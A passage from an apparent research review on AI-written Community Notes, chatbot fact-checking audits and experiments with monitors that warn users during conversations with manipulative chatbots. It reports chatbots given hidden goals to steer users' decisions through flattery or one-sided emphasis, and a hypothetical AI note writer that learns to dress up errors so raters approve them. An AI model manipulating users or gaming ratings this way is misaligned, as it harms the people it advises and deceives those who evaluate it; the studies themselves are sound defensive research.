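In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. Since AI writers arrived, the number of notes published per day has risen by 86%. Most of this increase seems to come from covering more posts. Among posts with a published note, 42% had no human-written proposal, and 30% had no AI-written one.

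These are the company's own figures, though the underlying data are public. They don't show how the design affects which posts AI writers choose. Both the quota and the first step reward an AI writer for choosing posts where people will agree on a note. That saves volunteers' time, but it probably steers AI writers away from the contested claims where context is hardest to find, and from obscure posts that few people will rate.

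A few operators now write much of the context that readers see. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. An earlier count in the Columbia Journalism Review put eight AI accounts' share at 5% to 10% a day. Human writing was also concentrated. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of all helpful notes in 2024. But a blind spot in one AI writer can affect thousands of notes, far more than a blind spot in one busy volunteer.

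X has also tried Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and revises it as volunteers suggest changes. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes from the first three months. The suggestions improved the ratings, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes were published, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of notes written by people alone.

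A shortage of raters explains much of this. The median collaborative note had five raters, half the practical minimum for publication, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, so each revision needed many new raters. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next.

### AI notes in a field trial

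Li and Bakker, who had worked on the June 2025 proposal, built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, including how other users had understood the post. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. Both models were inexpensive, and current ones might do better.

The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Only 814 of the posts had both kinds of note, but the main results were similar on those posts alone. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell them from human ones.

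Raters of every political leaning found a larger share of the AI notes helpful:

| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes' advantage over human-written ones was about 13 percentage points among neutral raters but only 6 among right-leaning ones, and it shrank towards both political extremes. Raters praised the AI notes' sources more often and complained less about bias or speculation. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people. People cited posts on X far more often than the AI did.

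Despite the better ratings, X published only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Timing explains at least part of the gap. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the pull towards zero holds back notes with few ratings. The gap nearly disappears in fairer comparisons:

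| Notes compared | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes on the same post written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The last row covers only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones, so it could hide a real difference in either direction.

Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. When one person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings tied 71% of the time. On X's own helpfulness score, the AI note beat the human note in 52.3% of pairs, but in only 46.4% when each post counts equally. About 4.1% of human notes ended up with the status "not helpful", compared with 1.1% of AI notes. These results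 fit an AI writer that seldom produces a bad note but doesn't usually beat a good human one.

The AI's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. On posts about AI-generated content, it was close to zero and not statistically significant. Writing notes on such posts requires judging whether content is genuine, and this AI writer had no reverse image search or watermark detector. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can add context to a chatbot's claims about cars.

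A more relevant weakness was the AI's judgement of whether a post needed a note. When raters criticised a note, they said it wasn't needed in 37% of cases for AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The AI had often taken a joke or an opinion literally. It had already skipped 29% of the posts it retrieved because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone. People later wrote notes on 39% of the skipped posts, but X published a human note on only 8% of them, which suggests that the AI was usually right to skip them.

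### Finding what is missing

An annotator that searches for the dealer's claim will find that the award is real and may stop there. *GitSearch* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that first identifies what a reader would still need to know.

GitSearch has three steps. In the first, a language model reads the post, along with any unpublished notes on it, and lists the *gaps* in the information. Each gap belongs to one of six types: an unsupported claim, a contradiction, a vague reference, missing context, a source that needs checking, or missing coverage. The model describes each gap, gives it a severity from 1 to 5 and suggests a search query. In the second step, a model with web access searches for answers to the most serious gaps and writes up the evidence. In the third, a model condenses the evidence into a note. It can't search, and it may cite only links that appear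 in the evidence.

One test post claimed that Democrats had voted to have the US government publish child abuse images. The post didn't name the law, so GitSearch flagged the reference as vague. Its search identified the law as the Epstein Files Transparency Act and found that it explicitly prohibits releasing such material. A search for the post's own words might have missed this.

Singh and colleagues tested GitSearch on 488 posts about US politics. It produced notes for 99% of them, whereas a method that summarises existing notes could handle only the 54% that had some. Human judges preferred GitSearch's notes to those from an ordinary web search with the same search budget in 59% of comparisons. They preferred GitSearch's notes to published human notes in 69% of comparisons, mainly because the AI notes gave more of the necessary context.

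For the car, a "missing context" gap could lead to the query "Which cars in this class have won safety awards this year?", which would find the rival. But GitSearch may not list this gap. When a post has no earlier notes, the method prioritizes each unverified statement in it, which would direct the search back to the dealer's award. In a manual check, the six gap types captured the information needed for a targeted search in 82% of cases, so GitSearch would miss some gaps anyway.

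All 488 posts also already had a published human note, so the trial shows that GitSearch can find context for posts that need it, but not that it can avoid adding context to posts that don't.

### Coverage and delay

X gives AI writers four feeds of posts. The smallest contains posts for which several users have explicitly requested a note. The largest also includes posts with a single weaker sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true.

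| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of a post in the feed | Posts with published human notes that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

The posts in even the largest feed account for only 8.1% of post views on X. In four weeks, that feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer's first model let through 116,649 of them. The system then drafted notes for 76,787, submitted notes for 8,981 and got notes published on 946, or about one in 720 of the posts in the feed. Many of the others presumably needed no note, but nobody has counted how many needed one.

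Agreement is also scarce. X publishes about one proposed note in ten, and Laprevotte reports that Meta, which uses a similar system, published 6%. In Singh and colleagues' collection of US political posts, only 3.6% of notes had the status "helpful". However, ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a non-profit's submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that trust could fall if notes appeared more often on controversial posts.

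ISD also found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its published note. Roughly 80% of the engagement with a post has usually happened by the time a note appears, according to research that Laprevotte cites. AI can reduce the time it takes to write a note, but volunteers still need hours to rate it. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. In Li and Bakker's trial, the AI notes that were published appeared a median of 7.4 hours after submission.

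A car buyer in a chat window can't wait that long, and no crowd of volunteers can see the conversation. An annotator could reuse notes that people have already approved. Li and colleagues suggest this for X, where the same claim often reappears in slightly different words, but they warn that attaching notes to posts that don't need them could damage trust. The annotator could also publish a new note immediately if a model predicts that people on both sides would approve it. X's data are well suited to training such a model, but readers would then be relying on predicted rather than actual human approval.

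### What it costs

Forethought estimated in *Design Sketches* that checking a post would cost between 1 and 10 cents. Desai and colleagues recently used GPT-6.1 Sol to check the authorship of documents of about 750 words, at 2.7 cents each, which is within that range. At that price, checking everything a person reads in an hour would cost about 54 cents, assuming they read 250 words a minute, or 15,000 words in total. This covers only one question about each document, with no web search and no note.

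Highlighting loaded rhetoric as a person reads needs far more computing. Forethought put it at 3 million tokens for an hour's reading. An hour's text is only about 20,000 tokens, so the system would process some 150 tokens for each one the reader sees. The bill depends almost entirely on the model:

| Average price per million tokens | Cost of an hour's reading |
|---|---|
| $10 | $30 |
| $1 | $3 |
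| $0.10 | $0.30 |

Few people would pay the top price to read the news. A cheaper design would run a small model on everything and a stronger one only on doubtful passages.

Based on the Community Writer's figures and Forethought's 1 to 10 cents a post, checking every post in the largest feed would cost $7 to $72 for each note that X eventually published. Checking only the posts that pass the first model would cut this to between $1.20 and $12. The true cost is probably higher, because the Community Writer writes up to six researched drafts for a post and runs two of its checking models five times each.

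Volunteers' time may be the scarcer resource. The 108,169 ratings in Li and Bakker's trial led to 451 published notes, or about 240 ratings per note. If a rating takes 30 seconds, each published note took about two hours of rating. That is a lot of work for a note under one obscure post, but if an annotator could show the same approved note to 10,000 buyers who had heard the dealer's award claim, the rating time would be less than a second per buyer.

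## "Faithful": whether the notes are accurate, complete and even-handed

Volunteers' helpfulness ratings are only indirect evidence that a note is accurate. A note is *faithful* if it is true, its cited sources support it, it omits nothing that would reverse its effect, and the annotator treats comparable speakers alike.

The note on the dealer's award reads, "The award is real, but it comes from a motoring magazine. A rival model won this year's award from an independent crash-test body." If both sentences are true but the note links to last year's results, its source doesn't support it. If the dealer's car went on sale too late for this year's award and has since scored higher than the rival, the note is true and well sourced but steers the buyer towards the less safe car.

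Now suppose the first dealer's note has none of these faults, but the annotator never adds a note when the rival's dealer also boasts of magazine awards and leaves out better ones that other cars have won. The first dealer's note then passes three tests and fails the fourth. Nobody could discover this by reading that note alone, because they would also need to see that the rival's claims got no note.

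In their trial of GitSearch, Singh and colleagues measured something close to the first three tests. Two evaluators each judged notes on 50 posts about US politics:

| Notes | True | Supported by sources | Contains all necessary context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitSearch | 99% | 91% | 87% |
| AI with ordinary web search | 96% | 89% | 65% |
| AI summaries of earlier notes | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| Published human notes | 94% | 87% | 69% |

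Every kind of note scored highest on truth and lowest on context. Between 77% and 87% of GitSearch's notes passed all three tests, compared with between 50% and 69% of the human notes. The exact figures depend on how many notes failed more than one test. GitSearch had only one false note in 100, but the sample is so small that its true error rate could be about 5%.

### Will better models fix the errors?

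Tarsney accepts that an annotator must be factually accurate, and that this requires solving *hallucination*, the tendency of language models to confidently assert invented facts. He is optimistic about this because he considers hallucination a capability problem, which should shrink as models improve. He expects deception, which he considers an alignment problem, to become more serious. If he is right, annotators will become both more accurate and more needed as models improve.

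Studies of AI answers about the news support this only in part. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists reviewed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about current events and found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger version of the study with the BBC. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to DW.

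They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. On the BBC's questions, the overall figure had fallen from 51% to 37% in less than a year, according to ASIS International.

The EBU and BBC reported significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in less than 25% of each other assistant's. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Much of the sourcing problem therefore came from Gemini, and probably from how it handled citations. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), so there seems to have been no newer round of the study.

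Other results got worse. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asks chatbots about false stories in circulation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, The Decoder reported. Refusals fell from 31% to zero over the same year because the chatbots had gained web search. The share of answers that debunked the story must therefore have risen too, from about 51% to 65%.

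This complicates Tarsney's distinction. Developers had chosen to have the models answer questions that they used to decline, and to rely on whatever a search turned up. The models had not become less capable. An annotator's operator can make the opposite choice and have the annotator stay silent when it finds no good evidence, though it would then cover fewer statements.

More recent tests differ on how much has changed. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots did well, though the AI summaries above some search results were less reliable. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that when the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude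 and Grok, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Debunking a known false story may be easier than getting every detail of an election right, and an annotator has to do both.

### How automatic claim checking works

A program that checks a text, or checks a note before readers see it, usually splits the text into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each, and asks a model whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The program retrieves passages only from the pages a note cites when testing whether those sources support the note, and searches more widely when testing whether the note is true.

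Errors can enter at each step. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a post referred to an unnamed document only as "this". GitSearch correctly listed the vague reference as the most serious gap, but then interpreted "this" as *moharebeh*, a charge in Iranian law, and wrote a note about the wrong subject.

Retrieval fails if the best evidence isn't online yet, or if the search returns a propaganda site. Some chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 test cited such sites as sources, according to Euronews (2025).

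The last step can go wrong even when the sources are excellent. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok, X's chatbot, repeatedly said the video appeared to be real, based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were accurate accounts of the war, but they couldn't show that the video was genuine.

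Small error rates compound across steps. If each of the three steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the program handles one claim correctly about 86% of the time. The note on the award contains two claims, so the program would get both right about 74% of the time.

Better evidence seems to help more than better reasoning. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models gave claims fine-grained truth ratings, a harder task than choosing between true and false. Relying on memory, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. They still did poorly with advanced reasoning and web search, and high-quality, curated evidence improved the results most. For the car example, a maintained database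 of crash-test results would probably help more than a more capable model with a search engine.

### Claims that are true but misleading

Most fact-checking tests cover whether a claim is true, so there is little direct evidence on true claims that mislead. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' trial, in which GitSearch supplied all the necessary context in 87% of cases and ordinary web search did so in 65%. An annotator would probably do worse, because people had already written a successful note on every post in the trial.

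Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 grade the notes from 1 to 5 against the published human ones. Across all posts, GitSearch's notes averaged about 2.7 both for matching the human note's facts and for completeness. On posts whose main problem was missing context, both grades fell to between 2.2 and 2.3. GitSearch did best when a post made an explicit claim that a search could confirm or refute. GPT-5.2's helpfulness grades correlated only moderately with people's (0.45), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

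In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found the same weakness in chatbots. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But several models presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it, so a resident of Scotland could be misled by an answer that is correct for England. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, likewise reports that chatbots can get facts right while failing on context and judgement.

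Consumer advice is closest to the car example. The consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about investing a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, when the real allowance is £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot gave confident advice without correcting the figure. An annotator would need to check the text it receives more carefully than they did. Meta AI had the lowest overall score in the test, at 55%, while ChatGPT scored 64% and Google's AI search summaries about 70%.

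### Chatbots as fact-checkers in live news

People on X already use Grok much like an annotator, tagging it under a post to ask whether the post is true. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport reached 6.8 million views, and Grok answered 312 questions about it. DFRLab found that before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's answers wrongly confirmed damage at Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It began citing the note almost as soon as the note appeared, and its answers improved.

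Grok seldom has such help. *Fact-check?* examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Of these, 968 eventually displayed a note, but only 55 did so before the first question to Grok. Grok answered in a median of 59 seconds, while the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. A fast annotator would face the same problem, since it would have to judge many claims before anybody had done research it could cite.

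In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied nearly 1.7 million requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on X. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. When the researchers used Grok through its developer interface, its agreement with the fact-checkers was not significantly different from their agreement with each other, so the version on X was probably not the best the technology could do.

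From February 2026, Full Fact also asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was about to debunk. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, mostly about fake or mislabelled images and videos. It didn't publish the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online, where Gemini could find them.

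### Slanted sources

An annotator could be accurate in every note and still favour one side. Singh and colleagues scored the political leaning of cited websites from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right), using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. GitSearch's sources averaged −0.33 with a Gemini model and −0.59 with a small GPT-5 model, while those cited in published human notes averaged −0.38. All three averages are mildly left of centre, and the two models differed more from each other than either did from the human notes.

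A left-leaning average doesn't prove that the notes are unfair, because the best evidence on a question may be in a left-leaning newspaper. Verdict counts are also inconclusive. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that both bots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts, as human fact-checkers and crowds also did in earlier work. Republican-leaning accounts may have posted more false claims, or the bots, fact-checkers and crowds may all share a slant. A better test would give the annotator matched pairs, such as two campaign messages, one from each party, that both leave out the cost of a tax plan, and compare how often it adds a note to each party's messages.

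Language is another source of bias. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI audited six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was cited most of all. An annotator with the same bias could miss the relevant crash test if a Polish or Indian body had published it only in the local language.

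The rules for displaying notes can also create an imbalance. On the posts that *Fact-check?* examined, volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, 27% of all the notes. X displayed none of them because its scoring code excludes confirmations, so a speaker who tells the truth but isn't believed gets no help. An annotator could add a short confirmation in such cases, though this would give readers more text to read.

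### When the annotator and the speaker make the same mistake

An annotator is most useful when its errors are independent of the chatbot's. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 10% of its statements, and an annotator misjudges 10% of the statements it reads. If their errors are independent, one statement in 100 is wrong and goes uncorrected. That rises to six in 100 if the annotator misses 60% of the chatbot's errors because the two learned from similar data.

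Full Fact's list suggests that such overlap is common even between companies. It includes 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before Full Fact published its article. In 12 of these, models from two or more companies made the same mistake. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real. Most of the cases involve images, and the list leaves out claims that every model got right, so it can't show how often errors coincide in general.

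Grok and Perplexity, by contrast, gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts both had rated, and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. So two models can differ enough for one to catch some of the other's errors. An operator would be wise to build the annotator on a model from a different company than the speaker's, and to give it sources that the speaker doesn't use.

Shared errors matter less when the speaker misleads on purpose. If the dealer instructed its chatbot never to mention rival awards, an annotator built on the same model but without that instruction could still mention them. But if the chatbot omits a rival's award because the model didn't look for one, the annotator may not look for one either.

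### Approval and truth

So far, notes approved by people who usually disagree seem to be fairly accurate. In research that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes about COVID-19 vaccines on X to be accurate, though vaccines are a favourable subject because there are plenty of authoritative sources. The human-written notes in Singh and colleagues' trial had also won approval from both sides, and 94% were true, but only 69% contained all the necessary context. Raters may not notice an omission unless they already know the missing fact.

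Training an AI writer on ratings could weaken the connection, through the "helpfulness hacking" that Li and colleagues warn about. A simple example shows how an operator could miss it. Suppose 90% of an AI writer's drafts are accurate, and raters approve 40% of the accurate drafts and 10% of the inaccurate ones. After training, the writer makes just as many errors but presents them so well that raters approve 40% of those drafts too:

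| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are accurate | 90% | 90% |
| Drafts that raters approve | 37% | 40% |
| Published notes that are accurate | 97% | 90% |

The approval rate rises while the share of published notes that are wrong more than triples. An operator who looked only at ratings would conclude that the training had worked. Li and Bakker's AI notes also received good ratings, but these are evidence that raters approved of the notes, not that the notes were accurate.

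This also complicates Tarsney's premise. A model that could write a more accurate note but writes whatever pleases raters has an alignment problem, and greater capability would make its errors harder to spot. Tarsney's evaluators would investigate before rating, so they should be harder to fool than volunteers on X, but each rating would take far longer.

### What an audit would have to measure

Readers can't be relied on to find these errors. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so a citation that doesn't support its note could go unnoticed for a long time.

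An audit should therefore score each of the four tests separately. Forum AI reported that 90% of chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but a developer can't tell from that figure alone which of these to fix. Auditors would also need to examine statements that the annotator did not annotate, including some true but misleading ones with known omissions. Otherwise an annotator could get a perfect score by writing only a few easy notes.

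An audit should hide which assistant wrote each answer, as the EBU does. Several people should judge each note, because professional fact-checkers often disagree, and the audit should publish how often the judges agreed. It should test the version the public uses and repeat the same questions over time, as Full Fact does, because an answer can change overnight.

The sample size auditors need depends on what they are testing. If they check 300 randomly chosen notes and find none false, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all notes are false. Testing even-handedness takes more data. To reliably detect that the annotator adds notes to 60% of one party's misleading statements but only 50% of the other's, auditors would need nearly 400 comparable statements from each party.

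Auditors could measure shared errors by giving the annotator false statements from several companies' models, including the model it is built on, and comparing how many it misses from each. They could catch the approval problem by having experts check a random sample of published notes after each round of training. If the ratings go up while the experts' scores go down, the operator should stop training on the ratings.

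## "Protective": what annotations do to beliefs and decisions

An accurate note can still fail to help. The car buyer may not notice it, may read it and still think the dealer's car is the safest, or may accept it and buy the car anyway. Researchers therefore distinguish three outcomes: whether people notice manipulation, whether they believe less of what the manipulator tells them, and whether they decide differently. Three experiments from 2026 tested annotations during live conversations with manipulative chatbots, and a change in one outcome did not always come with a change in the others.

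### A private adviser

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain et al., 2026) tests a *warden*, a second model that reads both sides of a conversation and privately advises the user. It can't see the chatbot's hidden reasoning. After each chatbot message, it either stays silent or sends the user a short warning with a risk level and one suggested action. It can't block or change anything.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with a chatbot's help. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund that paid the broker most, in two of the four conversations, picked at random, and was honest in the other two. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations, and the others never had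 one.

The manipulative chatbots got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Their success fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. For hiring it fell by only 19 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Discussing two candidates always involves weighing strengths and weaknesses, so one-sided emphasis may be harder to recognise. This suggests that a warden may also help less in the car example, where the chatbot also misleads by what it chooses to mention.

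The warden also did harm when the chatbot was honest, lowering the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In one investment conversation, the warden objected that the chatbot kept emphasising a particular fund, although that fund had the best expected return. In a hiring conversation, it treated an honest chatbot's doubts about a candidate as an attempt to overturn the user's choice.

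Some of this damage is debatable. Warned users often offered the coding assistant a few specific files instead of a whole folder. The researchers counted that as a failure for the honest assistant, but it may have been a sensible compromise. With the business plans, the warden moved people who had an honest chatbot towards the better choice. The figure of 8.6 also has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, assuming it compares two equal groups of about 120 honest conversations.

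Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know why the warden worked. People may have followed its advice, or its presence may have made them warier. In simulations where AI models played the users, manipulators' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it only announced a risk. This suggests that explanatory notes protect users better than bare flags, though real people may react differently.

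### What the false alarms cost

The experiment makes it possible to estimate when a warden does more good than harm. Let $p$ be the share of conversations that are manipulative. The warden prevents a bad outcome in 35.0% of those and spoils a good one in 8.6% of the rest. If both kinds of error matter equally, it improves decisions overall when

$$0.350\,p > 0.086\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{0.086}{0.436} \approx 20\%$$

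In the experiment, half the conversations were manipulative, so the warden came out well ahead. Where manipulation is rarer, it can be worthwhile only if a successful manipulation costs more than a spoiled honest exchange:

| Manipulative share | Manipulations prevented per 10,000 conversations | Honest exchanges spoiled per 10,000 | How many times as costly a manipulation must be |
|---|---|---|---|
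| 50% | 1,750 | 430 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 700 | 688 | 1 |
| 10% | 350 | 774 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 35 | 851 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 859 | 245 |

Suppose that when the warden spoils an honest exchange, a car buyer loses $100 on average because she turns down a slightly better deal. If one sales conversation in a hundred is manipulative, the warden saves her money overall only if a successful manipulation would cost her more than about $2,400. A loss that large is possible when buying a car but very unlikely when choosing a restaurant.

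These results depend heavily on the uncertain estimate of 8.6 points. If the true figure were 4 points, the break-even share would be about 10%, and a manipulation at the 1% level would have to be 11 times as harmful as a spoiled exchange. If it were 15 points, the figures would be 30% and 42 times. The calculation also counts only changed decisions, so a false alarm that the user ignores counts as no harm. In practice, it would waste her time and might teach her to ignore the next one.

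An operator could improve the odds by running the warden only where someone has a motive to manipulate, such as a sales chat, and leaving it off when a pupil asks for homework help. The operator could also issue only the high-risk warnings, but Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test that on people, and it would presumably miss some subtler manipulation.

### Changing decisions without being noticed

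In their AI Watchdog experiment, Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured both whether people noticed manipulation and what they decided. They divided 150 people into five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation, and the chatbot used a manipulative tactic at ten fixed points. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two groups got the barking dog's warnings during the conversation. One could dismiss a warning at once, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

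| Group | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged by users |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning, easy to dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the easily dismissed warnings reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. The effect was clearest in the hotel choice, where the chatbot praised the more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those given these warnings.

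Yet these people hardly ever flagged a manipulative message themselves, and afterwards they reported no more manipulation than the group without help. Across all five groups, 120 of the 150 participants never flagged one. Noticing manipulation didn't always lead people to resist it, either. People most often flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, but still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with them. They flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of those recommendations.

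The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, because making people stop and think reduces overreliance on AI in some simpler tasks. It may instead have distracted participants from the chatbot's message. But the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, and groups of 30 are too small to rank all five designs.

In the group with dismissible warnings, the dog flagged an average of 8.7 of the ten scripted manipulations, but also 4.1 of the 18 messages meant to be neutral. Judged by the script, about a third of its warnings were false alarms. These evidently didn't ruin the effect, but nobody in the experiment used an honest chatbot, so it is unknown how much false alarms would undermine good advice.

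Lower compliance isn't always an improvement. For example, a participant who rejected a reasonable sightseeing tip because it came with a compliment counted as a success. The hotel choice is better evidence because participants could look up the prices and ratings. However, none had to pay for the room.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues are uneasy about their result, because a monitor that changes what people choose without making them more aware of manipulation is itself a form of persuasion, and a dishonest operator could use the same method to steer people. By Tarsney's standard, the warnings were protective only if the participants would endorse their new choices after reflection, and the experiment didn't test whether they would.

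### Revealing the hidden aim

Smith and colleagues measured beliefs in their test of DISARM. Each of the 488 participants picked a topic they might ask a chatbot about, such as managing their money, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages. The chatbot secretly pushed a harmful view, for example in favour of high-risk financial decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

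Without DISARM, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden objective. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%, so on average the disclosures did not push people past their starting view in the opposite direction. Individual results had a standard deviation of about 23 points, so plenty of people with DISARM still moved a long way in one direction or the other.

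Two features of the design make this a favourable test. First, the interface had access to the chatbot's own plans, which revealed the hidden aim. Second, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. After the third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The same notice might have reduced an honest chatbot's influence just as much, but the experiment didn't test this.

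The participants' ratings give some reason to worry about this. Those who had DISARM rated the chatbot and its advice worse on all ten measures, including how capable it was. Their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the others. This general loss of trust was appropriate here, but a careful reader would not want it if the chatbot were honest.

Willingness to act changed less than opinions did. The groups differed by 0.52 standard deviations in willingness to act on the chatbot's advice, compared with 0.84 in trust in its intentions. Most DISARM users also did not become vigorous critics. Of the 1,927 messages people sent while using it, 40% simply continued the conversation, 28% argued with the content, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who pushed back more tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been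 harder to persuade from the start.

### Labels without an explanation

All three of these systems identified a problem in a particular conversation. A label that states only who or what wrote the text seems to do much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on arguments GPT-4o wrote for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. In July 2024, the researchers showed one argument to each of 1,601 Americans. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

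The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support differed by only 0.1 points from that of people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so a large effect is very unlikely. The word "expert" may have reassured some readers. Older people did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

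It isn't clear that the label should have worked. The researchers had asked for evidence-based arguments and corrected factual errors by hand. A reader who discounted a sound argument because a machine wrote it could end up further from what she would believe under semi-ideal conditions.

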